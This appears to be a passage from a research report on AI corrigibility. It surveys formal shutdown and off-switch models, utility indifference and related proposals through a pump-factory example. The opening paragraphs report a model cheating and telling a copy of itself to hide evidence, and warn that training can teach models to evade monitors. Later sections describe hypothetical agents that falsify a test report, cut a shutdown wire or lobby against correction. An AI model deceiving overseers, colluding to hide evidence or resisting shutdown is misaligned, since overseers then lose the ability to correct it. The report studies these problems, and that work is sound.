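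Mazeika warns that training may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared, the model tried to tell another copy of itself to hide evidence. A developer who penalises the cheating that monitors catch may end up selecting for cheating that they miss, as happened with Ofria's programs.

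METR published newer measurements in November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, the update added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

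Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, Newsroom America explains. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. With an automatic check, training can try a huge number of strategies and keep whatever scores well, including strategies no person would have thought of. But it will also reward a strategy that passes the check without doing the work, so the settings where freedom to choose any strategy adds most to the score are also ones where the score needs the closest inspection.

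## Do goals about histories and relationships limit the strategies an agent can find?

Designers who care how an agent treats its principal can act on that concern in at least three ways.

- They can write a *fixed procedure*. The agent carries out the steps in it and does not look for others.
- They can give the agent an outcome goal and a list of forbidden actions. The agent searches all its plans, drops those that contain a forbidden action and takes the best of the rest.
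- They can give it a history goal. The agent then rates each plan by the whole course of events it expects, including how the principal fares along the way, and searches for the plan with the highest rating.

People who say that corrigibility makes an agent less inventive are often thinking of the fixed procedure. Yudkowsky's comparison of a rule book with a hunter-gatherer, for example, is an argument against fixed procedures. An agent built on either of the other two designs still searches for strategies.

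### Three plans for a steel shortage

Suppose the pump factory's steel supplier goes bankrupt in March, and the agent could respond in three ways.

Plan C is in the designers' script. The agent buys what it can from approved suppliers, shortens the shifts, and produces 9,000 pumps that month.

Plan A is new. The agent works out that it can make casings from offcuts the factory has been selling as scrap if it changes the order of the cuts. It shows the manager the drawings, answers her questions and starts when she agrees. This yields 10,000 casings.

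Plan B is just as new. The agent makes the casings thinner than the manager believes and rewrites the test report so that she won't find out. This yields 12,000.

| Plan | Pumps | In the designers' script? | Manager informed? | Which agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | No | Yes | The one with the history goal |
| B | 12,000 | No | No, misled | The one with the outcome goal |
| C | 9,000 | Yes | Yes | The one with the fixed procedure |

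The history goal counts pumps and deducts 5,000 for misleading the manager, so the agent with that goal values Plan B at 7,000. Any deduction above 2,000 leads to the same choice. The agents with the outcome goal and the history goal can both think of all three plans, and they need the same knowledge of steel and cutting to do so. They differ only in which plan they choose. The agent with the fixed procedure never considers Plan A or Plan B.

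If an agent has a list of forbidden actions, its behaviour depends on what the list includes. If the list includes rewriting test reports, the agent can't use Plan B and may choose Plan A. But it may instead leave the report unchanged and send only thick casings to the test bench. A commenter on Byrnes's proposal compared such lists with the rules of a board game. Programmers can prevent a chess program from playing illegal moves because they know every rule in advance and can leave those moves out of the program's options. The commenter doubted that anyone could do this for corrigibility, since more sophisticated plans create new ways of being incorrigible.

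An agent can also comply with a list of forbidden actions by doing nothing. Suppose the manager's screen fails halfway through Plan A. An agent that is only forbidden to deceive her can keep cutting, because it hasn't told her anything false, but one whose goal includes keeping her informed has to find another way to reach her, and it can be as inventive in doing so as it is with steel.

The history goal still requires extra computation. If only one candidate plan in five keeps the manager informed, the agent has to generate about five times as many plans to compare the same number of acceptable ones. An agent with enough experience could avoid much of this work by starting from ideas it knows it can explain. In principle, it would still need some extra computation to predict effects on the manager as well as on the pumps. The amount of extra computation depends on how the agent comes up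 with plans.

Some safety proposals do narrow what an agent thinks about. Yudkowsky has suggested that a safe AI should avoid modelling human minds, partly so that it has less opportunity to scheme around them. Harms, who works with Yudkowsky and Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that such an AI probably couldn't be corrigible, because it has to distinguish a principal who says "shut down" as an order from one who is explaining what the words will mean. A relational goal therefore requires more knowledge of people than counting pumps does. Harms also imagines one system that designs cars and knows about nothing else, and another that checks the designs for long-term dangers but cannot see the first system's reasoning. If the design hides an AI in every car, both may miss the danger, whereas a single system with all the information might catch it.

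### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms set out the fullest proposal for a relational goal in 2024, called *Corrigibility as Singular Target*. He imagines a measure *C* that takes a history of the world, a principal and an agent, and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how corrigible the agent was towards the principal. The agent's only goal is to make this number high. Harms offers this partly as a reply to Yudkowsky, who had argued that corrigibility does not reduce to a utility function. Harms thinks it does, although he can't write the function down, just as he can't write a formula for the beauty of a poem but thinks it reasonable to train an AI to write beautiful poems.

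In words, he calls an agent corrigible if it robustly acts to give the principal the power to fix flaws in its structure, thoughts and actions. She must be able to fix them freely, which rules out an agent that secretly steers her decisions. The agent should also avoid causing problems she didn't foresee.

Harms argues that an agent with no goal except being correctable can still be useful for making pumps, because an instruction is a kind of correction. When the manager says "make pumps", she is trying to change what the agent does, and she would have less power over it if it ignored her. The agent makes pumps because she asked, and has no reason to continue once she withdraws the request.

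A corrigible agent does not do everything its principal would like. In one of Harms's examples, Alice loves ice cream and eats it to cheer herself up. One day she is sad and sends her agent to buy groceries, with no ice cream on the list. A sale leaves some money over, and the agent is fairly sure she would want ice cream if she were there. Harms agrees with a reader that an agent fully aligned with her wishes would buy it and a corrigible agent would not. He says the same about curing cancer. Even if the agent is certain that its principal wants a cure, it should put her in a position to bring one about and leave the decision to her. The agent can find such plans but does not carry them out on its own initiative, so any good they would have done before she thought to ask is lost.

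### Measuring power over an agent

Harms also tried to put the idea into mathematics, starting with the principal's power. His example is Queen Alice, whose servants bring her broccoli, cake or pizza. In one set of tastes, used as a yardstick, broccoli is worth −50, cake 10 and pizza 80. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time.

The formula defines Alice's power as the average value of her meal in one imagined case minus its average value in another, measured by the yardstick in both. In the first case, she orders according to the yardstick, but her real tastes are different ones picked at random. In the second, her order and her real tastes both come from the random set.

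| Servants | First case | Second case | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time, and each other dish 15% | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Read her real tastes from her face and ignore the order | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |

The last row shows why the formula is so roundabout. Servants who read Alice's face always bring her favourite dish, so she eats better than with any other servants. But nothing she does affects the meal, and Harms wants a measure that counts her as powerless.

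To define corrigibility in terms of power, Harms compares the agent's policy with one of doing nothing. He multiplies the power the agent adds by the similarity between the principal's values under the two policies. The similarity factor discourages the agent from rewriting her values to increase her power, but also from teaching her the history of philosophy, because that might change her mind. A reader pointed out that the factor also stops the agent from protecting her against manipulation by other people. Harms agreed and called this version obviously inadequate.

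Harms ran into a different problem when he extended the measure over time. If every moment counts equally, an early order to make paperclips keeps its weight forever, however often the principal says she has changed her mind. The agent may also refuse to shut down, because shutting down would deprive her future self of an obedient servant. He suggested giving most of the weight to the present. The present principal can still ask for a ten-year plan, so the agent doesn't need a ten-year goal of its own. This addresses one reader's worry that such an agent would plan poorly for the long term.

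### What Harms later found wrong

The following year, Harms reported that an agent maximising his formula would try to ruin the world, because the formula subtracts one case from another. An agent can raise the difference by making the first case better for Alice, as Harms intended, or by making the second case worse.

In a simplified version of the dinner, Alice has three possible favourite dishes, all equally likely. Her favourite is worth 100 to her, the other two are worth nothing, and poison is worth −100 whatever her tastes. She always orders her favourite. Obedient servants score 100 in the first case and 33.3 in the second, so her power is 66.7.

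Now suppose the servants can read Alice's tastes. They bring what she ordered if it doesn't match her tastes, and poison if it does. If her order is unrelated to her tastes, it matches them by accident one time in three, so the average is ⅔ × 100 − ⅓ × 100 = 33.3. If she orders what she likes, it always matches, so the average is −100. The formula gives Alice a power of 133.3, twice what she had with obedient servants, even though in practice she would usually get poison, because people mostly order what they want.

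Harms considered dropping the subtracted term. The agent would then try to satisfy the most typical values whenever an order was ambiguous, and it might gather power until the ambiguity cleared up. He decided to keep the formula only as a warning. None of the researchers who read his work seemed to have noticed the problem, though he says few had checked the mathematics.

The mistake shows that a goal isn't safe just because it is about a relationship. A planner that maximises a faulty score for the relationship will exploit the fault, much as Sims's creatures fell over to score well for speed. The mistake doesn't refute the idea of a relational goal, though. Harms had said from the start that nobody should train an AI on the formula, and that carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour would probably work better.

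Harms also became less hopeful about getting to corrigibility by gradual repair. He had originally drawn on Christiano's idea of a basin of attraction, in which a nearly corrigible agent helps its designers fix its remaining flaws. He now points out that two agents can behave almost alike and still be very different inside, so the last improvement might require building a new kind of mind. He compares the designers to engineers who adjust a grinding engine until the noise stops. The engineers find out whether they fixed the fault by running the engine, but running a flawed superintelligence could cause an irreversible disaster. He still prefers corrigibility to human values as a target because it is simpler and a near miss might be recoverable.

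### Can corrigibility share an agent with other goals?

Byrnes's agent rates each plan both on paperclips, an outcome goal, and on whether humans will remain in control, a history goal. He expects it to learn the idea of human control much as people learn the idea of "going to the football game", which covers the journey, the match and what usually happens afterwards. He argues that such an agent could still invent things and carry out long plans without a person supervising each step. He notes that people care about more than future outcomes and still invented rocket engines.

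Harms thinks mixtures of this kind are unsafe because the agent's other goals may weaken its corrigibility. He also objects to assembling corrigibility from parts such as a willingness to shut down. He compares this to growing an animal's organs separately and stitching them together, even though each organ depends on the whole animal to survive.

The seriousness of the first objection depends on how the agent combines its ratings. If it adds them, as in the steel example, it will mislead the manager whenever doing so gains more than 5,000 pumps. A more capable agent will find more opportunities of that size, so a penalty that works this year may be too small next year. Multiplying the ratings has a similar weakness. If Plan A has a control rating of 1 and Plan B a rating of 0.5, A scores 10,000 and B only 6,000, but another deceptive plan with a rating of 0.5 and 30,000 pumps would score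 15,000. One critic of Byrnes used multiplication as an example and expected a powerful optimiser to find plans that scored highly but that nobody wanted.

Designers can instead put the ratings in strict order of priority. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent separate utility functions for deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task, and weights them so that the task never outweighs the others. The task reward has to be limited, because no fixed weight can outweigh an unlimited reward. Nayebi proves that the resulting agent is corrigible in a formal shutdown game. Outside such a game, tiny chances of a violation can dominate what the agent does, a drawback Carlsmith identified in absolute prohibitions. Strict priority also gives no protection if the agent's measure of deference is wrong.

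Making corrigibility the only goal doesn't remove every trade-off. If the manager orders 30,000 pumps by Friday and the agent can make them only by not keeping her informed, then obeying her and informing her conflict, and *C* has to rank the two. If she cancels the order, Harms's agent has no further reason to make pumps, while Byrnes's agent still has paperclips as a goal after humans tell it to stop making them. For that reason, Harms's agent should be easier to correct, if anyone can build it. Byrnes presents his sketch as a direction for research and has since said that he is somewhat more sceptical of it.

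### Passing the test instead of behaving well

Suppose the factory's designers train a program to recognise whether the manager is in control, and the agent scores its plans by what that program will report. Any plan that fools the program would then score well, including one that feeds it a recording of a contented manager. Critics of Byrnes's proposal raised this problem, and he answered with the example of Sally, who wants to save the rainforest. Sally judges a plan by what she now thinks it will do to the forest, so she would refuse a machine that made her falsely believe she had saved it.

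This answers one version of the problem well, because an agent that applies its own idea of control to the events it predicts has no reason to fool a recogniser later. But its idea of control can still be wrong. Byrnes adds a second campaigner, Ahmed, and asks whether moving every tree and animal to another planet would count as saving the rainforest, or whether razing it and running a perfect simulation would. Sally and Ahmed may disagree, even though both sincerely want to save it. An agent and its principal could likewise disagree about what counts as "control".

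Searching harder makes such errors more dangerous. Suppose the agent, using its idea of control, wrongly approves one misleading plan in a thousand, and the errors are independent. If it examines 100 misleading plans, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. If it examines 10,000, it will almost certainly approve at least one. If that plan also yields the most pumps, the agent will choose it.

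Byrnes suggests that the agent could notice when a plan is so strange that the agent's concepts stop fitting together, and then either lower the plan's score or ask a person. Lowering the score reduces the risk but makes the agent less inventive. If the agent deducts 1,500 pumps for unfamiliarity, Plan A falls from 10,000 to 8,500, and the agent goes back to the designers' script and Plan C. Asking the manager about Plan A takes some of her time but keeps the extra thousand pumps, provided she can understand the answer.

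An agent with a history goal is free to use new strategies only to the extent that it can recognise good conduct in situations nobody anticipated. How often it fails depends on its training. "The manager remained in control" is harder to define than "there are 10,000 pumps in the warehouse", so designers will probably need to be more cautious, at least at first.

### What the agent has to remember

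A history goal may require the agent to remember facts that don't affect production. If the agent has to treat the manager differently depending on ten independent yes-or-no facts about their past dealings, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, so a planner that stores a separate value for every state in a table would need 1,024 times as many entries. For a factory with 5,000 states, the table would grow to 5,120,000 entries, and the agent may never visit most of those states during training.

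The record takes up only ten bits. The work multiplies by a thousand when a planner learns about each combination of the ten facts separately, which it can avoid by applying what it learns about one combination to the others. How to make steel casings, for example, doesn't depend on whether the manager approved last week's overtime. A goal of never misleading her may need just one of the ten facts. Any goal that depends on the past therefore requires some memory in principle, but it need not multiply the work by a thousand.

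The harder part may be deciding what to record. The agent can easily log that it sent her the drawings, but it may have to infer from her questions whether she understood them well enough to object. If it records every message as understood, its memory will be a reliable record of what it sent but not of what she understood.

### Can training produce such a goal?

Thornley worries that relational goals may be harder to train reliably because they involve preferences about richer things. A trainer who sees only the number of pumps can't teach the agent to be honest with the manager, because that takes evidence of what happened along the way.

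In the steel example, Plan B yields 2,000 more pumps than Plan A. If trainers catch the deception one time in ten, the penalty must exceed 20,000 pumps for honesty to have the higher expected reward. Even then, an agent that can tell when trainers are looking does best by being honest only then. A larger penalty doesn't help when the chance of getting caught is zero. This difficulty depends on the training method, and trainers can reduce it by inspecting more of the agent's work or by having it imitate good conduct instead of only rewarding results.

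Harms prefers to train with examples, beginning with a narrow set of familiar tasks. He would try to list everything that would count as manipulation within those tasks and train the agent to be passive everywhere else. The trainers would then gradually allow it to do more. A reader worried that the examples might mix several ideas of manipulation, and that the agent would learn one of them by chance. Harms agrees that an early agent would almost certainly learn the wrong lesson in many ways, but he expects one trained this cautiously to err on the side of doing too little. He is more optimistic than Thornley because he thinks corrigibility is one fairly simple idea, much simpler than human values, and that a learner finds simple ideas more easily.

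Neither Harms nor Thornley settles the matter by argument. Harms's trouble with his formula is only weak evidence for Thornley's view, since people learn many concepts that nobody can define by seeing examples of them. But Harms's training plan would restrict the agent's strategies during training. An agent that stays passive outside familiar tasks won't suggest making casings from scrap until its trainers have allowed it to experiment with the production line.

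### Waiting for the principal

Keeping people informed also takes time, and better training can't remove all of it. If the manager needs ten minutes to understand each decision, she can review 48 in an eight-hour day. An agent that could make 480 decisions a day has to slow to a tenth of its speed if it needs her informed approval for every one. If it needs approval only for the one decision in ten that is hard to reverse, she has just enough time to review those 48, and the agent can still make 480 decisions a day.

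An agent can shorten the ten minutes by explaining its decisions well and grouping them sensibly. Some delay is unavoidable, though, because no agent can wait for a person to understand a decision and also act before she understands it. The delay also rules out some plans. If another factory offers its surplus steel at half price to whoever accepts within five minutes, an agent that must first explain the purchase will miss the offer.

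The principal may not want so much information. Harms gives the example of a battlefield, where involving a person in every decision could be a serious disadvantage. He argues that if an agent keeps people informed only because they usually like it, it will stop when they would rather not be bothered, and he doubts that such an agent is still corrigible. If a manager instead gives standing permission to buy steel below a certain price, the agent can buy the half-price steel and tell her afterwards, but she gives up the chance to refuse that purchase.

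## What does corrigibility cost in formal models?

Waiting for a person's decision can be worth the delay if she knows something the agent doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a human and a robot that has an off switch. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but it is unsure what a possible action is worth to her. It can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

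Suppose the pump factory's agent is considering a new alloy, which is worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the manager can tell whether the alloy is good, she will approve it if it is and stop the agent if it isn't. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the agent does better by leaving its off switch alone.

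Now suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*, which is more than 2 as long as *e* is below 0.4. But if the agent knows that the alloy is good, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − *e*), so deferring to her lowers the expected value by 10*e*.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version of the first result. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The human's decision must depend on the action's value, though. If a manager pressed the switch at random half the time, the expected value would fall from 2 to 1, and the agent would have a reason to bypass her.

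The incentive to wait also shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. Suppose its belief about the alloy's value follows a bell curve with mean 2, and the manager never errs. Waiting is worth about 3.1 more than acting when the standard deviation is 10, about 0.17 more when it is 2, and less than 0.01 more when it is 1. An agent that learns its principal's wishes well therefore gains little from her supervision, and even a small error rate on her part can outweigh that gain.

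### Principals who make mistakes

A constant error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model of an imperfect human, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The human allows an action of value *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With β = 10, the human misjudges an action worth +10 or −10 about 27% of the time, but one worth +30 or −30 only about 5% of the time. If people err like this, deferring to them loses value mainly on decisions that matter less. But a manager may be just as likely to misread a gauge when the whole factory is at stake.

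"The Off-Switch Game" uses a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car as an example of a principal who shouldn't have an off switch. The car has fairly good information about what it is supposed to do, and the child can't judge whether it is doing it.

Designers might try to keep an agent deferential by making it less certain than its evidence justifies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that this reduces the value the agent produces, and that the loss is larger when it has more actions to choose from. Suppose one of two alloys is worth +10 and the other −10, and the agent's evidence identifies the good one 90% of the time. A manager vetoes every bad proposal, so a bad proposal yields 0 instead of −10, but the good alloy goes unused. Using the evidence is then worth 9 on average, and proposing an alloy at random is worth 5. If there are ten alloys and only one is good, using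 equally reliable evidence is still worth 9, but a random proposal is worth only 1.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), by Smitha Milli and colleagues, models a robot that receives orders from a human and can infer her preferences from them. The paper defines the robot's *autonomy advantage* as the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following her orders. A blindly obedient robot has an advantage of zero because it always follows them. The largest possible advantage is the difference in reward between the best orders she could have given and the ones she gives, so a robot that learns her preferences well gains more from disobeying when her decisions are worse.

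For example, if one in five of the manager's orders is wrong and each wrong order loses 100 pumps, an agent that overrides only the wrong orders gains an average of 20 pumps per order. But if it also overrides a quarter of her correct orders and loses 100 pumps each time, it gains nothing overall. The autonomy advantage is therefore an argument for disobedience only if the agent can tell wrong orders from correct ones. Corrigibility is meant partly for agents that are wrong about what people want, and such an agent may be just as confident as one that is right.

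The Off-Switch Game also makes the human's decision the robot's only source of information. Suppose the manager errs 20% of the time and the robot could instead use a laboratory test that errs 5% of the time. Asking her is worth 4, while bypassing her and relying on the test is worth 5.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, gather the information and decide for itself.

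### Paying the agent not to care

The Off-Switch Game assumes that the agent already aims at its principal's utility, which nobody knows how to ensure. *Utility indifference*, proposed by Stuart Armstrong in 2010, can be applied to an agent with any goal. It compensates the agent for what it loses when someone stops it.

In the earlier shutdown example, the factory makes 100,000 pumps if it runs all year and 40,000 if the manager stops it in June. Under utility indifference, the agent gets a credit of 60,000 if she presses the button, so it scores 100,000 either way. The agent would lose 5,000 pumps by cutting the wire, or lose something by alarming the manager so that she presses the button, and would gain nothing in either case.

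A fixed reward for being stopped would have to equal exactly what the agent loses by stopping, and designers can't know that amount in advance. Holtman (2020) demonstrates the problem with a simulated car factory in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. Each petrol car earns 2 points until people press a button to end petrol production, and loses 2 points after that. Each electric car earns 1 point both before and after the press. At each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button after six steps, but the agent lobbies to delay them. In one setting, raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 points stops the lobbying. At 1.5 points the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one.

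Armstrong's solution was to have the agent compute the compensation at the moment of the press. Holtman's *safety layer* uses the same idea. When people press the button, the agent receives

*f* = *V*(normal goal) − *V*(goal after the press),

where *V* is the total reward it could expect from that point on under each goal. If ten steps remained and later rewards counted in full, petrol cars would have earned 200 points and electric cars will earn 100, so *f* is 100. The agent then has no stake in when people press the button. In Holtman's simulations, it builds petrol cars for six steps, switches to electric cars and never lobbies, even when a single act of lobbying could delay the press by five steps.

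### What indifference leaves out

An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the button. The factory agent would remove it if doing so saved a single pump. According to Holtman, Soares and colleagues proved in 2015 that the designs they considered don't ensure that an agent's successors also obey shutdown commands. Holtman attributes part of this negative result to their model, which places the utility function outside the world, where nothing can change it. In his own model the reward function is a physical part of the agent, so the agent has a reason to preserve it, including the part that governs its behaviour after a button press.

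That incentive is limited. In one of Holtman's simulations, a creature called the Bribal Cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it removes the correction term from its reward function. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its reward function, it refuses until the offer reaches about 5,000 cars. An even larger penalty could make it spend heavily on protection against meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter its reward function.

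Indifference also makes the agent plan as though nobody will press the button. In another simulation, the agent can halt petrol production for one step to build a better petrol line. It does this in the sixth step, even though it knows from a perfect forecast that the press comes at the end of that step, so it gives up ten petrol cars for a line it never uses. It also refuses to give up one car early on to prevent a breakdown that later ends electric production. As a result, after the press it builds electric cars for three steps and then nothing for the rest of the run.

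Holtman fixes the second problem with a large penalty whenever the agent could no longer do a minimally acceptable job after people press the button. This protection slightly reduces the agent's performance, even if people never press the button. The penalty also stops the agent from building a second petrol line that nobody can turn off. It doesn't cover a subordinate agent that builds only petrol engines, because the goal after the press counts complete cars.

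He also tried reducing the compensation to 90% of *f*. The agent then gave some weight to what happened after the press and avoided building the unstoppable line, but it also began to lobby a little. If an agent prepares for a correction because it cares about the result, it has some reason to influence whether the correction happens. Holtman's penalty avoids this by requiring the same preparations whenever the press comes.

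Holtman proves that his agent is corrigible if the world meets certain conditions. For example, the agent must be able to preserve its reward function, and physical processes must not depend on which of the relevant reward functions it has. Pressing or disabling the button must also leave the agent worse off. In the simulations, the agent presses or disables the button if doing so is made just 1% more productive. He suggests using the physical design and encrypted messages so that interference takes a lot of resources.

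### Why patience makes shutdown harder

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley proves three theorems about why such balances are hard to find. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates the first. An agent can prevent its shutdown button from being pressed, cause it to be pressed, or do neither. Thornley assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that it prefers higher chances of better results, and that it plans by reasoning backwards from its later choices. Under these assumptions, if the agent prefers some result it expects without a press to one it expects with a press, it will reliably prevent the press, and if it has the opposite preference, it will cause the press.

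The agent therefore leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between being stopped and carrying on. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is rare when the agent's preferences are complete. Suppose it is indifferent between stopping in June with 40,000 pumps and running all year with 100,000. If the year's output rises to 100,001, it prefers to carry on. Utility indifference avoids this problem by recalculating the compensation whenever the numbers change.

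The third theorem describes a trade-off between patience and shutdownability. The more weight an agent gives to the future, the more it will give up to influence the button. Suppose the factory makes 1,000 pumps a week, and the agent values each week at a fraction γ of the week before. All future weeks together are then worth 1,000 × γ/(1 − γ) pumps to it now.

| Weight on next week, γ | Value of all future weeks | Buys a machine that costs 5,000 pumps now and adds 1,000 a week? | Most it would pay to avoid certain shutdown |
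|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | No | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | Yes | 9,000 |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | Yes | 99,000 |

An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 will give up little to avoid shutdown, but it also won't buy a machine that pays for itself in five weeks. Any agent patient enough to buy the machine would also give up 5,000 pumps to keep running. An agent with an ordinary outcome goal is less capable if it passes up useful investments, even if nobody ever tries to shut it down.

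*Myopia*, which here means setting γ to 0, therefore looks like a poor route to corrigibility, because a completely myopic agent that won't resist a shutdown next week also won't maintain its machines.

### Foresight without a stake in the future

A myopic agent can still act with foresight if its immediate reward is a prediction of long-term results. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, uses this to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The construction has three parts:

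1. Designers give the agent a way to refuse corrections at no cost.
2. For each action, the agent predicts how much long-term reward its original goal would yield if it took that action and refused corrections.
3. The agent receives that prediction as an immediate reward for choosing the action, whether or not it refuses corrections, plus a small bonus if it accepts them. It gives no weight to later rewards.

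The new reward is *Q*(*s*, *a*) for refusing corrections and *Q*(*s*, *a*) + δ for accepting them, where *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the prediction for action *a* in state *s* and δ is the bonus. In the factory, the manager presses the button with probability one half, cutting the wire loses 5,000 pumps, and the bonus can be worth a single pump.

| Plan | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire, ignore a stop command | 100,000 | 100,000 |
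| Leave the wire, obey a stop command | 70,000 | 100,001 |
| Cut the wire, ignore a stop command | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Cut the wire, obey a stop command | 95,000 | 95,001 |

Under the original goal, the agent leaves the wire alone only because it can ignore the command. Under the transformed goal, it still leaves the wire alone, but obeying is slightly better than refusing. Both free refusal and myopia are necessary. Without free refusal, the predictions would favour cutting the wire, and a myopic agent would cut it for the immediate reward. Without myopia, the agent would have a reason to stay running to collect more rewards.

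Hudson's main theorem covers every *basic* goal, meaning one that doesn't value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake. The transformed goal is corrigible in the sense that the best actions are the same whether or not the agent's goal is guaranteed to survive official corrections. Until the first request for a correction, the agent also gets the same expected reward, measured by the original goal, as an agent that still has that goal. Hudson also proves that no other corrigible goal does better by that measure when the agent's goal is guaranteed to survive corrections.

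The claim about performance requires that the same action in the same situation lead to the same results whatever the agent's goal, except for which goal it ends up with. The manager would violate this condition if she gave an agent more freedom because she knew it would stop when told. Hudson expects such violations to favour corrigible agents. The transformed agent may also outperform the original if the original can't refuse without losing some performance. In the factory, the original agent cuts the wire and makes 95,000 pumps, while the transformed agent makes 100,000 if nobody presses the button.

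The guarantee ends when the manager asks for a correction. If she stops a healthy factory in June, it still loses 60,000 pumps. Because the agent values its actions as if it would refuse corrections, it may, like Holtman's agent, start a job that is valuable only if finished, even when it knows that she will probably interrupt it. Hudson relies on the original goal to ensure that shutdown does no harm.

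The transformed agent also has no reason to avoid disabling the button by accident. If moving a conveyor belt saves 100 pumps but cuts the wire, the agent will move the belt. Hudson notes this kind of side effect, and also that blocking corrections must always leave the agent at least slightly worse off, since otherwise it has no reason to avoid blocking them. Designers must also actually give the agent a way to refuse, which is risky because if training fails to instil the new goal, they will have made it easier for the agent to ignore them.

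For most realistic tasks nobody can calculate *Q*, so Hudson proposes training part of the agent's network to estimate it. That part might then steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. Hudson suggests having two predictors compete to prevent this. The theorem's no-performance-loss result does not cover this extra training and computation.

### A narrow meaning of "non-consequentialist"

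Hudson also considers corrections that arrive during an action. A goal is *interruptible* if it is corrigible and the possibility of such a correction never changes which actions are best. The transformed goal is interruptible because the agent gets its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out.

Hudson proves that, under a further condition, every interruptible goal is *non-consequentialist*. Hudson defines such a goal as myopic, with a reward that depends only on the current state and the chosen action, not on the state that follows, so *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *f*(*s*, *a*). The further condition is that for every action there is a second action that might trigger a correction. The chance that it does must exceed the total difference between the two actions in how likely they make each result without a correction.

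To see why the result is plausible, suppose the factory agent is rewarded for pumps that exist at the end of each hour. Because it might be interrupted, it will choose a slower job that can survive an interruption over a faster one that can't. An agent that has received its reward before starting work has no such reason to choose the slower job.

An agent whose goal is "non-consequentialist" in the theorem's sense can still do what this report has so far called consequentialist planning. For example, the function *f* may be a prediction of pump production over the next ten years, and the agent may have compared thousands of plans to compute it. The theorem restricts when the agent receives its reward and what the reward can depend on, but it doesn't prevent the agent from thinking about results. The restriction applies only to interruptible goals. Hudson notes that a goal can be both corrigible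 and consequentialist if corrections take effect only after the current action ends.

### Comparing only lives of the same length

Thornley's own proposal, from 2025, gives up complete preferences instead of patience. A *trajectory* is a possible run of the agent, from startup until someone shuts it down. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It therefore doesn't prefer a long, productive run to a short one, however many pumps the long one contains.

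Thornley proves that, given some other conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to run for each length of time. It behaves as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. For example, if the factory agent could stop in June or run until December, it would ignore how likely each is when choosing what to do.

| Plan | Pumps if stopped in June | Pumps if running until December |
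|---|---|---|
| Leave the wire | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Cut the wire | 35,000 | 95,000 |

Cutting the wire makes a June shutdown very unlikely, but the agent ignores that. It compares the plans within each column and leaves the wire alone because cutting it is worse in both. This works even if the agent's preferences between lives of the same length are badly wrong. An agent that wants to cover the country in pumps would still not give anything up to avoid being shut down, although it might do great harm before anyone pressed the button.

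Hudson objects that the proposal can reduce performance, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. Suppose the factory will almost certainly close in June. A new production line would reduce output by 10,000 pumps by June but increase it by 30,000 by December. If the agent gives closing in June and running until December equal weight, it builds the line and almost certainly loses 10,000 pumps. Performance can also suffer when nobody intervenes. If a June shutdown is very unlikely, the agent may still rush production to gain 10,000 pumps by June, even though this loses 8,000 by December.

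An ordinary planner would take into account how likely it is to be shut down. But an agent that planned its investments this way, and also saw that its actions could change that likelihood, would have a reason to disable its shutdown mechanism. Holtman's, Hudson's and Thornley's agents all avoid this problem by making some decisions as if they had false beliefs about shutdown. How much performance they lose depends on how often people intervene and how much the agents need to prepare for intervention.

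### Ranking deference above the task

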